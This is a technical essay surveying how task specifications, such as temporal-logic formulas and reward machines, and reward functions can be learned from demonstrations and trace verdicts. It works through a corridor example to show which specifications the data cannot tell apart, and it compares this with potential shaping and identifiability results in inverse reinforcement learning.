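The test used a grid of 64 cells where the robot slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task was the same as before, with a limit of ten steps. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off, and the learner was not told that this demonstration had failed.

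| Candidate | Log-likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Reach a recharging tile | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to 1. The scores of the individual rules don't simply add. "Avoid lava" scores much lower than "true" on its own, yet adding it to the other two rules raises their score from 15 to 27.

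In a second test, the only demonstration was a failed attempt to recharge without touching lava. The causal model still gave the full task more than three times the likelihood of either rule alone or of "true". The older model ranked the full task last.

The researchers chose the few candidates in these comparisons by hand. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* later removed that restriction by pairing a maximum-entropy planner with any algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples. But a wider search does not break ties. An infeasible trace has probability zero under random actions, so it drops out of every calculation in both models. The proof therefore applies, and A and B get the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say good priors are essential to avoid overfitting but leave open how to set them.

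### A likelihood that counts clauses

Not every method satisfies the condition in the proof. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) wanted a likelihood that works without knowledge of the environment or the demonstrator. Their formulas are conjunctions of three kinds of clause: something always holds, a subtask eventually gets done, or one subtask comes before another. Each additional clause doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula. They set the penalty for violating the formula so that one violating demonstration cancels four satisfying ones.

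After ten direct runs in the corridor, this rule favours F d ∧ G ¬w over F d by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, the same figure as in the first row of the table. But it also favours F d ∧ F p over F d by 1,024 to 1, even though these two formulas are equivalent in the corridor, where the robot cannot avoid the shelf. Adding the clause that the parcel comes before the desk gives another factor of 1,024. The likelihood depends on how someone writes the formula, so it can favour one formula over another even when the demonstrators would have produced the same recordings with either in mind.

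Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between inferred and true specifications, both in a simulated navigation task and for people setting a dinner table. They measure similarity by the share of clauses the two formulas have in common. They also count "extra" orderings, which the learner inferred but the true task doesn't contain, and say these over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. That is fair as long as the extra order remains possible to follow and takes little added effort. The paper also includes a second likelihood that depends only on whether a demonstration satisfies the formula. The proof applies to this likelihood too, and it gives A, B and C the same score after ten direct runs.

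### Cheaper routes that nobody took

A dry run is stronger evidence when staying dry requires a longer route. Suppose boxes in the hall lengthen the dry route to five moves, while crossing the wet floor still takes four. If the demonstrators always take the shortest route that the task allows, one dry run now eliminates A. With β = 3, a single dry run favours C over A by about 21 to 1, and ten favour it by about 17 trillion to 1.

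*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) bases a method on this inference. The method is given the system's dynamics and the quantity the demonstrators are trying to minimise, such as path length. It infers which states are off limits, which in temporal terms means learning G ¬u for an unknown region u. Every state on a demonstrated path must be safe. Every path between the same endpoints that does better on the objective must contain at least one unsafe state, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The method samples these better paths and solves an integer program for an unsafe region consistent with both conditions.

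A 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region illustrates the gain. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible unsafe regions, about 34 million.

| Demonstrations | Regions left, using the safe paths only | Regions left, using cheaper paths as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

Further demonstrations cannot narrow down the last three specifications. They differ in which of two cells they treat as unsafe, and no choice of start and goal gives a more efficient path through only one of those cells. The learner can tell that at least one of the cells is unsafe, but not which.

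Chou and colleagues also prove that if the system can move at most Δx in one step, a learner can be sure a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. A path that goes deeper has to pass through this outer shell first, and a violation there already explains why the demonstrator avoided the path. If movement is continuous, the shell shrinks to the boundary. Rules about what to do after a mistake are hidden in much the same way, because the first mistake is reason enough to avoid the whole trace.

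If the learner knows that the region is a box, for example, finding enough of the edges also determines the inside. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations (2019)* shows that the learner can then infer at most what the outer shell implies, given the assumed family of shapes. Safe states have no comparable limit, because each lies on some optimal demonstration, as *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty (2020)* points out. In the corridor, though, every run starts at S, and no shortest run from there will show that A permits the wet floor.

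### From forbidden places to temporal formulas

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) applies the same inference to whole formulas. It assumes that each demonstration satisfies the task and costs at most 1 + δ times the minimum cost of satisfying it. Any trajectory that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must then violate the task, because otherwise the demonstration would cost more than the assumption allows.

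The learner can produce its own negative examples. It proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then uses a planner to search for a trajectory that satisfies the formula with too little effort compared with the demonstrations. If the planner finds one, the learner adds it as a trajectory that the correct formula must reject, and tries again. It allows longer formulas only when no short one works. If the planner always finds such a trajectory when one exists, and the true formula is in the search space, the procedure returns a shortest consistent formula.

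In the original corridor, the planner would search for a way to reach the desk in fewer than three moves and find none. A and C would both remain candidates, and A would be selected because it is shorter. The maximum-entropy model and the clause-counting rule both select C from the same ten runs.

How many formulas remain possible depends on how good the learner assumes the demonstrators are. If it assumes only that they succeed, every formula the demonstrations satisfy remains, including trivial ones. Chou and colleagues define an intermediate assumption, spec-optimality, which roughly means that demonstrators go out of their way to visit or avoid a region only if the task requires it. The strongest assumption is that each demonstration is optimal. They prove that each stronger assumption leaves the same set of formulas or a smaller one.

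Even the strongest assumption cannot distinguish two formulas when their solutions are equally efficient. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On one floor plan, the most efficient path reached the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so the learned formula left out that part of the order. A demonstration on another floor plan, where the robot had to double back, supplied the missing part.

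A robot arm preparing a drink gave a similar result. The arm had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, and the learner had two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. With δ set to 0.7, a trajectory counted against a formula only if its cost was less than about 59% of the demonstration's. The first two formulas the learner proposed let the arm visit the button and the cup in either order. From one starting position, fetching the cup first would have had a much lower cost, which ruled out both formulas. From the other, changing the order did not lower the cost, so that demonstration alone could not have revealed the required order.

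Both demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could hand over the cup, and the learned formula doesn't include it. The region was a deliberate distractor, so leaving it out was correct. But passing through it took no extra effort, and the same two demonstrations would also have fitted a task that required it.

These methods all need some account of why demonstrators act as they do, and many of their conclusions about untravelled routes come from it. Roy and Huang avoid the problem because their teacher judges traces instead of producing them, so one answer about the wet crossing would distinguish A from C whatever the value of β. In their environments the first ten traces come from random actions, which can reach places a competent person would avoid. The teacher in their experiments is a program that checks each trace against the true formula, so it never gives a wrong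 answer. People may be less reliable when judging traces through a spill they have never dealt with.

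## What can a learner recover from everything one environment allows?

A learner that can go anywhere in an environment does not depend on where demonstrators choose to go, so it can tell A ("reach the desk") from C ("reach the desk and never touch the wet floor") by trying the wet route once.

The learner still can't tell A from B ("collect the parcel, then reach the desk"). However long it explores, it gets the same verdicts under both tasks, so it returns A with the same probability q under both. It is therefore right with probability q when the task is A and at most 1 − q when the task is B.

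At best, a learner can guarantee a specification that agrees with the true one on every feasible trace. Several algorithms provably achieve this. Their specifications differ on infeasible traces because of how the algorithms are designed, since the data contain no information about those traces.

### Learning a reward machine by trial and error

Xu and colleagues, who noted that several reward machines can encode one environment's reward, designed an algorithm that explores and learns a machine at the same time. It keeps a hypothesis machine and repeats three steps:

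1. Run an episode of q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the future reward of each action, using the hypothesis to keep track of progress.
2. Compare the rewards received with those the hypothesis predicts for the same labels.
3. If they differ, store the episode as a counterexample and find a machine with as few states as possible that fits every counterexample so far.

Because the robot sometimes acts at random, it eventually produces every feasible label sequence that fits into an episode. Xu and colleagues prove that, with long enough episodes, the algorithm almost surely settles on a machine that gives the same reward as the true one on every feasible label sequence. The true machine fits all the counterexamples, so the hypothesis never needs more states than the true machine. Each new hypothesis also differs from all earlier ones, so the changes must eventually stop.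 If the last hypothesis still gave the wrong reward on some feasible sequence, exploration would eventually produce that sequence and force another change, whereas infeasible sequences never occur and so cannot force a change.

"Long enough" in their proof means 2^(m+1) × (k + 1) − 1 moves, where m is the number of environment states and k the number of states in the true machine. If episodes end at the desk, B needs a machine with two states, one before the pickup and one after. The bound for the corridor is then 191 moves, although no delivery takes more than four. The bound is exponential because the proof converts the environment into an automaton that reads only labels. The product from the equivalence test, which tracks environment states, gives a much smaller bound of m × k² moves, or 20 in the corridor.

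In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) reach a bound of the same form for a harder problem, in which the learner sees only states and the agent's policy, without rewards or labels. They also call the problem ill-posed and aim only for a machine that leads to the same policy in the given environment.

In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car had to reach a destination in a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads and never stopping on priority roads. The algorithm found an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps, while two competing methods still received almost no reward after two million. In a typical run, the algorithm's final machine differed from the one the researchers had written, but the two agreed on every feasible label sequence. The car could therefore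 drive perfectly on that map without having learned the intended traffic rules.

### Verdicts on traces that never occur

A reward machine gives an output for every label sequence, including those that cannot occur in the environment. In the corridor, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for the label d fits every reward the robot can receive. An algorithm that minimizes the number of states will return this machine, which encodes A, even if the task is B.

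Finding the smallest machine is slow, so Xu and colleagues used a faster method in their experiments. It arranges the recorded episodes in a tree and merges states as long as the result still fits the episodes. Any transition missing at the end leads to an extra state "where the output is fixed but arbitrary". The convergence proof does not cover this version, though the researchers report that it usually finds an optimal policy.

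*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later learner with the opposite bias. Its program generates queries about whether the true machine would give certain rewards for a certain label sequence. To answer a query, the robot tries to produce the sequence, and a temporary machine rewards it for each label it reaches in the right order. If the robot hasn't succeeded after 500 episodes, the program records "no". It corrects the answer if the sequence turns up later, but an infeasible sequence never does, so the "no" stays. If the query were whether an empty-handed delivery in the corridor earns a reward, the recorded answer would be "no", which is right if the task is B and wrong if it is A.

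Both papers prove agreement on every feasible label sequence. But preferring few states favours the task without the parcel, while answering "no" by default favours the task with it.

### Steps that the building forces

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) had to deal with these gaps in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* because they wanted a learned task to carry over to other buildings. In their main example, a robot in a 5 × 5 grid must fetch coffee for a guest on a couch, turn on the television and then go upstairs. The grid also contains a carpet and a book, which are irrelevant to the task. The robot earns a reward only after finishing the whole task. It sees its position, the labels and the reward, but not the state of the task automaton, the finite automaton that records its progress.

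The program first estimates how the robot moves around the grid. It then fits a model of the grid and the automaton together, using a standard algorithm for models with hidden states. It extracts the automaton by merging states of this combined model, because two moves from the same combined state to cells with the same label must also lead to the same automaton state. The result is the environment-restricted automaton, the part of the true automaton that feasible traces pass through.

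Abate and colleagues prove that a robot might be unable to learn the whole automaton even if it could observe the automaton's state after every move. With enough random exploration, the robot could see and record every transition that feasible traces use, but it would never see those that only infeasible traces use.

A and B can differ in only one such transition. Suppose the robot in the corridor watches an automaton that moves to a second state at the pickup and from there to its accepting state at the desk. The robot never sees how the automaton responds to d before any pickup. The task is B if d would leave the automaton in its first state, and A if d would take it straight to the accepting state, since it would then accept every trace that reaches the desk.

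Abate and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Automata that accept different sets of traces can fit the same environment equally well, so in general a learner cannot verify that its automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment and of its combination with the automaton. In their counterexample, which uses the 5 × 5 grid, every path to one label passes through another label immediately beforehand, and the reward comes only at the end of the path. One automaton requires just the final label and the other requires both in order, so no episode can show which is correct.

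A learned automaton may require a step that the building forces on the robot, even though the task doesn't require it. The paper calls this effect "environmental bias". Abate and colleagues cite an argument that task specifications are better than reward functions because they are independent of the environment. That may be true of specifications people write, but a specification learned in one building can include requirements that come from its floor plan.

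### Deleting labels that the data do not need

Their repair removes labels that the automaton does not need. The program takes each label in turn, tentatively assumes that it has no effect, and merges any states connected by an arrow with that label. If the merged automaton still classifies every recorded sequence correctly, the program removes the label.

An automaton learned in the corridor might require p and then d. Deleting p merges the states before and after the pickup, but the automaton still accepts exactly when the robot reaches the desk, so the program removes p. Deleting d as well would make the automaton accept before the robot had reached the desk, when the robot had earned no reward, so the program keeps d and ends up with A.

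This corrects a mistake if the task is A, but removes a real requirement if the task is B. The data are the same in both cases, so the program can't distinguish them. Abate and colleagues describe the step as choosing the automaton that needs the fewest labels, and they say this minimises the bias but don't claim that it eliminates it. The choice is sensible in a house full of carpets and books, where most labels are irrelevant to any one task, but less so if engineers have labelled only the things that matter.

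The test also treats every occurrence of a label the same way. Suppose the corridor robot can walk back from the desk, and its task is to visit the desk and then return to the shelf. It has to pass the shelf on the way out, so the learned automaton may require p, then d, then p again. Only the last p belongs to the task. Deleting both would make the automaton accept at the desk, before the robot has returned to the shelf, so the test fails and the automaton keeps both. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a further check for labels that entirely surround another one. That check can also show only whether the simpler automaton fits the recorded sequences.

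### Choosing which traces to ask about

Trial and error can spend many episodes on traces that settle nothing. Roy and Huang's learner picks its traces deliberately and asks a teacher to accept or reject each one:

1. Get verdicts on ten traces from random actions.
2. List every formula up to a given size that fits the verdicts so far. This list is the version space. A smallest formula in it becomes the hypothesis.
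3. Pick another formula from the list as a rival, and search for a feasible trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree.
4. If there is no such trace, discard the rival without asking anything.
5. If there is one, ask the teacher about it, and remove every formula that gives the wrong verdict. This always removes either the hypothesis or the rival. If the hypothesis goes, the rival replaces it.
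6. When no rivals are left, add the formulas of the next size that fit all the verdicts, and continue up to the size limit.

Suppose every episode in the corridor ends at the desk, the teacher has C in mind, and four formulas fit the verdicts so far: A, B, C and G ¬w ("never touch the wet floor").

| Hypothesis | Rival | Feasible trace that separates them | Teacher's verdict | Formulas removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
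| A | G ¬w | nothing, p, nothing, w, d | reject | A, B |
| G ¬w | C | none | no question | C |

After one question, the learner returns G ¬w, which doesn't mention the desk. In the corridor this is a correct answer, because the robot can't avoid the desk.

Roy and Huang prove that this procedure works provided that the true formula is among those the learner considers and the search always finds a feasible distinguishing trace when one exists. If environment-relative equivalence divides the formulas under consideration into N classes, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial traces and ends with a formula equivalent to the true one in that environment.

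The bound holds because formulas in the same class accept the same feasible traces, so an answer either keeps a whole class or removes it. Each answer removes at least one class, and none can remove the class of the true formula. The four formulas in the table form two classes, so one question was enough. With larger sets of formulas, the bound is usually far above the number of questions needed, because a single answer tends to remove many classes. On traces without an environment, the learner searched through as many as 5.1 million formulas and never needed more than 22 questions beyond the initial ten.

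The teacher's answers determine the class of the learned formula, and the search order determines which formula in that class the learner returns. Because the learner tries smaller formulas first, it always returns one of the smallest formulas in the true formula's class. Once it has dealt with all formulas of that size, its hypothesis is equivalent to the true formula in the given environment, so no later answer can refute it. In Taxi, F g ("deliver the passenger") and F(p ∧ F g) ("pick up the passenger, then deliver") belong to the same class, so the learner returns F g whichever one the teacher has in mind.

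### Eighty successes and thirty exact matches

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 formulas. Twenty had no environment, so the learner could ask about any sequence of labels. The other 16 came from four environments: seven from Office world, three from Taxi, and six from two layouts of DoorKey, a grid in which the agent needs a key to open a locked door. These environments have 62 to 154 states. Roy and Huang ran the learner five times on each formula, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 100 runs without an environment and 80 with one.

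| Result when the learner compares every rival | No environment | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with an equivalent formula | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that returned the target formula itself | 85 of 100 | 30 of 80 |
| Average number of traces labelled, including the first ten | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Average number of equivalent rivals discarded per run | 12 to 20 | 296 to 310 |

In the environments, two formulas count as equivalent if they agree on every feasible trace. All 80 runs there returned a formula equivalent to the target in this sense, but in 50 of them it was not the target itself. DoorKey has pairs of equivalent formulas much like the pair in Taxi. The goal lies behind the locked door, so an agent that reaches the goal must already have opened the door, and "open the door, then reach the goal" is equivalent to "reach the goal".

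The environments may not be responsible for all 50 mismatches, because some may be the target rule written differently. Without an environment, 15 runs missed the target formula, but each found one that agrees with it on every trace. The number of such rewordings depends on the software. When Roy and Huang replaced their list of formulas with a logic solver, exact matches without an environment fell from 85 to 50, although every run still found an equivalent formula.

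The formulas that the learner discarded as equivalent to its hypothesis are better evidence. It discarded at least 15 times as many in the environments as outside them, even though it generated far fewer formulas there, an average of 57,000 per run compared with 916,000. Walls, doors and fixed starting points had removed the traces that would have distinguished the discarded formulas from the hypothesis.

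The runs with an environment also needed fewer labelled traces, partly because there was less to distinguish and partly because the target formulas were shorter. For targets with five symbols, runs needed an average of 15.7 labelled traces without an environment and 14.0 with one.

These experiments used nearly ideal conditions. The learner had a complete map of each environment, a teacher who never made mistakes, and a limit on formula size that was always one symbol above the target's size. Allowing longer formulas quickly increases the computation required. With a limit of nine symbols, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

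The teacher can also give hints in words, but even a hint that names the missing step may not help. Suppose a taxi user says that the cab must pick up the passenger before delivering, and someone translates this into F(p ∧ F g). The learner gives priority to formulas that reject every trace the hint rejects, but it checks this only on short feasible traces. Among those traces, F g rejects the same ones as the hint, so it passes the check, and the learner still returns it because it is shorter.

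### Why random tests miss wrong formulas

Comparing the hypothesis with every rival takes time, so Roy and Huang also tried having the learner rank the rivals, compare the hypothesis with only the top three, and stop if none of them led to a question. In the environments, this succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the ranking. Equivalent formulas often filled all three places, so the learner stopped while the list still contained formulas it could have ruled out. The simplest ranking, smallest formulas first, succeeded in only 5 of 35 runs in Office world.

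Across four rankings, the shortcut produced 135 wrong hypotheses in the environments and 44 without one. Roy and Huang used them to find out whether random testing would catch the mistakes. The test draws fresh traces at random and asks the teacher about each, and the hypothesis fails at the first disagreement. If a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such traces, it passes n tests with probability at most

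(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

Passing 60 tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 5%. Passing 300 lowers this to 1%.

| Wrong hypotheses | Caught within 60 tests | Caught within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| No environment (44) | 44 | 44 |
| Environments (135) | 3 | 21 |

The 21 include all 15 from DoorKey, but only 6 of 105 from Office world and none of the 15 from Taxi.

The undetected errors were consistent with the statistical guarantee. Roy and Huang checked the undetected formulas on 20,000 random runs, and each disagreed with its target on at most 0.2% of them. At that rate, 300 tests miss the error more than half the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes about 1,500 tests.

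The test runs used random actions and lasted about ten steps on average. Ten random actions will rarely deliver a passenger, because the cab has to reach them, pick them up, drive to the right place and drop them off. A formula that misclassifies every delivery could therefore pass almost every test, even though a competent driver would make a delivery in every episode.

Every hypothesis equivalent to its target in the environment necessarily passed the tests. More tests, or tests with a better driver, would eventually expose a formula that is wrong about some feasible trace, but they could not show whether the user of the taxi meant F g or F(p ∧ F g), because the two are equivalent in that environment.

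## How does this compare with rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from its choices in a known environment, by looking for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. Researchers have worked out the ambiguity of these rewards in more detail than that of temporal formulas. Some of their results apply directly to formulas, but others don't, because a reward function assigns a number to every step, while a formula is true or false of a whole trace.

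Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with formally introducing the problem, and note that it already acknowledged the ambiguity. Ng and Russell described which rewards fit the observed policy when the agent acts optimally and the reward depends only on the current state. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell then picked the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). This rule breaks ties between rewards that fit, just as a preference for short formulas breaks ties between specifications.

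### Moving reward from one step to another

The best-known way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. Then replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms sum to

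[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero if the episode has ended and shrinks towards zero if it goes on forever. Shaping therefore lowers the total reward of every episode from s₀ by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of 8 for entering the desk and 0 for any other move, with γ = 0.5. Let the potentials be Φ(S) = 1, Φ(P) = 4, Φ(H) = 2, Φ(W) = 10 and Φ(D) = 0.

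| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S → P | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 |
| P → H | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 |
| H → D | 8 | 8 + 0 − 2 = 6 |
| H → W | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
| W → D | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |

Under the original reward, the direct route is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the wet route 0.125 × 8 = 1. Under the shaped reward, the direct route is worth 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1 and the wet route 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0. The direct route is worth 1 more in both cases. The shaped reward for stepping in the water is 3, and the next move offsets that advantage. Someone reading the shaped rewards could still mistake the 3 for a sign that the robot's owner wants it to step in the water.

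The cancellation works from any state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). In the hall, the two moves are worth 8 and 4 before shaping and 6 and 2 after it. An agent that compares actions by the difference in their values therefore chooses each action with the same probability before and after shaping.

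Equivalent formulas agree on every feasible trace. The two rewards in the table differ on every move the robot can make before it reaches the desk, yet its choices could never show which reward it has. The rewards differ only in how they divide an episode's score among its steps, and formulas involve no such division.

### Every reward that explains one policy

An optimal agent's choices show only which actions are best. If the corridor robot always takes the direct route, a penalty of 0.001 for stepping on the wet floor fits its behaviour as well as a penalty of a million. Cao and colleagues therefore study an agent that sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are. This agent maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assume the same kind of demonstrator, except that theirs gets a single reward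 for satisfying a formula instead of a reward on each step.

Write v(s) for the agent's value function, the most it can expect to collect from state s onwards, including the bonus for randomness. The agent's policy is then

π(a | s) = exp( [f(s, a) + γ E v(s′) − v(s)] / λ ),

where f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and E v(s′) is the average of v over the possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

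f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E v(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. A learner that knows π, γ, λ and the transition probabilities perfectly still has no information about v.

Suppose the corridor robot takes the direct route 90% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Three choices of v give the following rewards.

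| Move | v = 0 everywhere | Penalty for the wet floor | Reward for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| H → D | −0.11 | 0 | 4.39 |
| H → W | −2.30 | −2.20 | 0 |
| W → D | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the second column penalise the wet floor and give nothing for reaching the desk. Those in the third reward reaching the desk soon and don't penalise the water. These explanations are much the same as those for the direct runs under C and A. With enough recordings, a learner that knew how much demonstrators hurried could tell A from C. But the sizes of the rewards can vary, so either explanation here can fit any share of wet crossings between zero and one half.

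Many algorithms implicitly assume the first column. Cao and colleagues point out that methods which take π(a | s) to be proportional to exp f(s, a) treat the agent as myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its next action.

With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers in the reward free, one for each state. The corridor has six moves, including staying at the desk, and the policy supplies one number, the probability of the direct route. Five numbers remain free, one for each cell.

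Any two of these rewards differ by a potential-shaping term, averaged over the next state. So if the environment is fixed and rewards depend on the state and action, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity for this kind of agent. An optimal agent's behaviour leaves much more ambiguity, because the rewards for the actions it rejects only have to be low enough to keep those actions suboptimal.

### What the data leave open and what a use can tolerate

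Skalse and colleagues describe ambiguity for many kinds of data by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the unlimited data the source would generate from it. This function partitions all possible rewards into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Even a perfect learner can identify only the group that contains the true reward.

An application also defines a partition. Let g(R) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Two rewards are interchangeable for that purpose if g(R₁) = g(R₂). The data are good enough for the application if

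f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which means that every group of the data's partition lies inside a single group of the application's partition.

| Unlimited data about one environment | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of every feasible episode | Shaping with potential 0 at the start; rewards on unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of whole episodes by a judge who errs more often on close calls | Shaping with the same potential at every start state; rewards on unreachable steps |
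| Episodes from an entropy-regularised agent | Any shaping; changes that keep each action's average reward the same; rewards on unreachable steps |
| Episodes from an optimal agent | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states it visits |

The first row comes closest to Roy and Huang's teacher, who judges whole traces. In the shaping example, exact totals would tell the two rewards apart, because the direct route scores 2 under one and 1 under the other. Comparing the routes would not, because their totals differ by the same amount under both rewards.

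Counterintuitively, comparisons with this kind of error can be more informative than error-free ones, which show only the order of two options, because the error rate also shows how far apart the options are.

Formulas fit into the same framework. A teacher's judgements of the corridor's two complete traces divide all formulas into four groups, according to which traces each formula accepts. Demonstrations that always take the shortest acceptable route divide them into only three, because a formula that accepts both traces produces the same recordings as one that accepts only the direct trace. Dynamics ambiguity is the ambiguity that remains within each of the four groups, and demonstrator ambiguity comes from merging two of them.

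If a data source can't distinguish two rewards, nothing computed from its data can either. The tie between A and B under every likelihood based on feasible verdicts is an example.

Skalse and Abate extend the framework in two ways. The first is a measure of how bad the ambiguity is. Given some distance between rewards, they define a group's diameter as the largest distance between two of its members (strictly, the least upper bound). If the diameter is small, the rewards that remain possible given the data are all similar. The data may still not suffice for a particular use, because that also depends on where the groups lie.

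The second extension covers learners with a wrong model of the agent, which assume that the data come from f when they really come from g. Such a learner's conclusions are safe only if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. The same condition can be applied to formulas. It fails in the corridor if the learner assumes that people pick evenly among acceptable routes when they always take the shortest. Direct runs made with A in mind then match exactly what the learner's model predicts for C, so more recordings would make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

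### Rewards for steps that never happen

Dynamics ambiguity has a direct counterpart among rewards. Skalse and colleagues call a transition possible if the environment gives it positive probability, and reachable if it also lies on some possible trajectory from a start state. For example, a move through a solid wall is impossible, while a move between two shelves in a permanently locked storeroom is possible but unreachable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward on unreachable transitions can take any value without affecting the episodes an entropy-regularised agent produces.

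A and B differ in exactly this way once the state includes whether the robot has collected the parcel. Let A give a reward of 1 for entering the desk with or without the parcel, and let B give that reward only with it. The two rewards then differ only when the robot enters the desk without the parcel. The move from the hall to the desk exists, but a robot without the parcel can never be in the hall. The theorem about unreachable transitions therefore applies to this pair, as does environment-relative equivalence.

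*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability result to environments with fixed-length episodes and infinitely many states and actions, such as continuous positions and motor forces. Two rewards lead an entropy-regularised agent to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by a shaping term and by changes on sets of steps with probability zero. These sets are the same for all such agents in one environment, so they depend on the environment and not on the reward. This resembles the zero-probability condition for formulas in a random environment.

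Optimal agents also leave states unvisited by choice, which is the counterpart of demonstrator ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in these states can be almost anything, provided that the rewards for the steps leading there compensate. In the corridor with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 8 for going straight from the hall to the desk, the step from the wet floor to the desk could have a reward of 100. The step onto the wet floor would then need a reward below 8 − 0.5 × 100 = −42, or the agent would have gone that way. Chou and colleagues' learner used the same kind of evidence when it inferred unsafe regions from more efficient routes that nobody took.

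### Formulas and rewards side by side

The table compares formulas under a teacher who judges every feasible trace with rewards under unlimited episodes from an entropy-regularised agent.

| | Temporal formulas | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Values | True or false, for a whole trace | A real number for each step |
| Can members of a class differ on reachable behaviour? | No | Yes, through potential shaping |
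| Can they differ on unreachable behaviour? | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit |
| Does the class depend on transition probabilities? | Not in a finite MDP, only on which transitions exist | Yes |
| Does it depend on the discount factor? | No | Yes |

Transition probabilities matter for rewards because an agent plans with averages. The robot leaves the slippery wet floor with probability 1/2 at each step. One reward gives 4 for leaving and 0 for staying, and another gives 0 for leaving and 4 for staying. Both average 2 per step, and the robot has no choice there, so it behaves the same under either. If the chance of leaving drops to 1/4, the averages become 1 and 3, and the wet floor becomes more attractive under the second reward than under the first. The same change would not affect which formulas are equivalent.

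Cao and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state and action, so they can't be split among outcomes in this way. Their classes of rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart still depend on the transition probabilities, through the average of v over the next states.

Shaping has to use the agent's own discount factor to leave its behaviour unchanged. For example, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 steps onto the wet floor about 2% of the time under both the original and shaped rewards from the earlier table. At γ = 0.9, it does so 31% of the time under the original reward and less than 1% under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues use such differences to narrow down the reward by observing agents with different discount factors or in different environments.

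A temporal formula is harder to recover in that it covers entire histories, most of which are infeasible, though it has no per-step rewards to confuse. An ordinary reward is harder to recover in that its values can change in infinitely many ways without affecting behaviour, though it covers only single steps, all of which are reachable in many environments. Reward machines have both problems because they track histories and assign numerical rewards.

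### Learning a machine from choices alone

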